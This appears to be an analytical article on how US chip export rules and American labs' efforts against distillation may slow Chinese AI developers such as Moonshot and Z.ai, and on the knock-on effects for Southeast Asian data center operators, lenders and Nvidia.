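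People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). This is the most direct estimate of the effect on any Chinese developer, but it describes the worst case, and Moonshot could probably keep some small rentals. A longer interval also needn't halve the rate at which Moonshot's models improve, because a model that takes a year may improve more on its predecessor.

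Another laboratory, Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but the release was delayed. One person blamed the delay partly on American companies' defenses against distillation. The chip rule was only a week old when Reuters reported this, so it is very unlikely to have caused the original delay. The same person said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

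### Why a small laboratory has more to lose

A laboratory has to serve its users before it can train anything, so a moderate loss of chips can cause a severe loss of training. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips, half of them abroad, and needs 3,000 to serve its users, which leaves 7,000 for training. If it loses the foreign half, only 2,000 are left for training, a drop of 71 percent. A large company with 200,000 chips, 40,000 of them abroad, might need 100,000 for its users. Losing the foreign chips would cut its training capacity from 100,000 chips to 60,000, or by 40 percent, and it could recover some of that by postponing less urgent work.

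Moonshot was short of chips before the rule. After it launched Kimi K3, it nearly ran out of server capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers while it added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

Large companies can also pay more than independent AI labs. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. ByteDance can make up the shortfall with advertising revenue from its video apps, Alibaba with revenue from e-commerce, and Tencent with revenue from games, while an independent lab has to raise the money from investors. ByteDance and Alibaba also design their own chips, and all three companies can place orders large enough to interest Huawei.

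Small laboratories may bear part of the larger companies' losses. Alibaba reportedly supplied the 20,000 chips on which Moonshot trained K3. If Alibaba lost its chips abroad, it would have good reason to keep more of the rest for Qwen. Moonshot's forecast of a doubled interval is therefore probably too pessimistic for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

### Training with less computing

Chinese developers have years of practice working with too few chips. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on China that limited computing and capital were among the reasons China's AI industry focuses on making efficient models and getting businesses to use them. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, the design saved far more computing than a large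 company is likely to lose under the new rule, but developers tend to choose flattering comparisons.

Chinese developers also learn from the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that the methods are becoming more sophisticated, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A company that lost 23 percent of its chips could make up for the loss by becoming 1.3 times as efficient. Distillation would save far more than that if it cuts the computing needed for a model severalfold, as Epoch AI thinks.

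But distillation works only while developers can get answers from the stronger models. OpenAI and Anthropic are making that harder, and Z.ai's delay suggests they are having some success. If distillation had cut the computing needed for a model to a third, a developer that lost it would need three times as much. That would be a bigger setback than losing the rented chips, and it would come just as those chips became harder to get. Chinese developers can still distill from models that anyone can download, including each other's, but these are usually weaker than the best American ones.

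The two restrictions also make forecasts hard to interpret. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the lag could reach nine months and attributes this to the combined effect of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be only two months longer than the average lag since 2023.

### Operators, lenders and Nvidia

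Southeast Asian operators may suffer more than ByteDance. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of the working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63 percent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. The most exposed operators are Bridge and DayOne, which depend on ByteDance and together hold 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. They can't use the exemption for American firms because they are Chinese-linked companies.

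Data centers in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, and Southeast Asian banks provided 31 percent of that amount. Lenders have already delayed an extension for one company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese clients, Yicai Global reports. Operators that reserved electricity for Chinese tenants may also owe penalties if they don't use it, according to Mustaffa's source.

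It is easier to find new uses for chips that are already running, since the small drop in B300 rental prices suggests that other customers want them. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of the pricing firm Liquid Compute as saying that Asian data centers are "trying to broker it into the US". Nvidia has even less at stake. Using public trade statistics, Nanos and colleagues estimate that about $11 billion or more of its business is at risk in 2026, roughly a tenth of what it earned from data centers in a single quarter.
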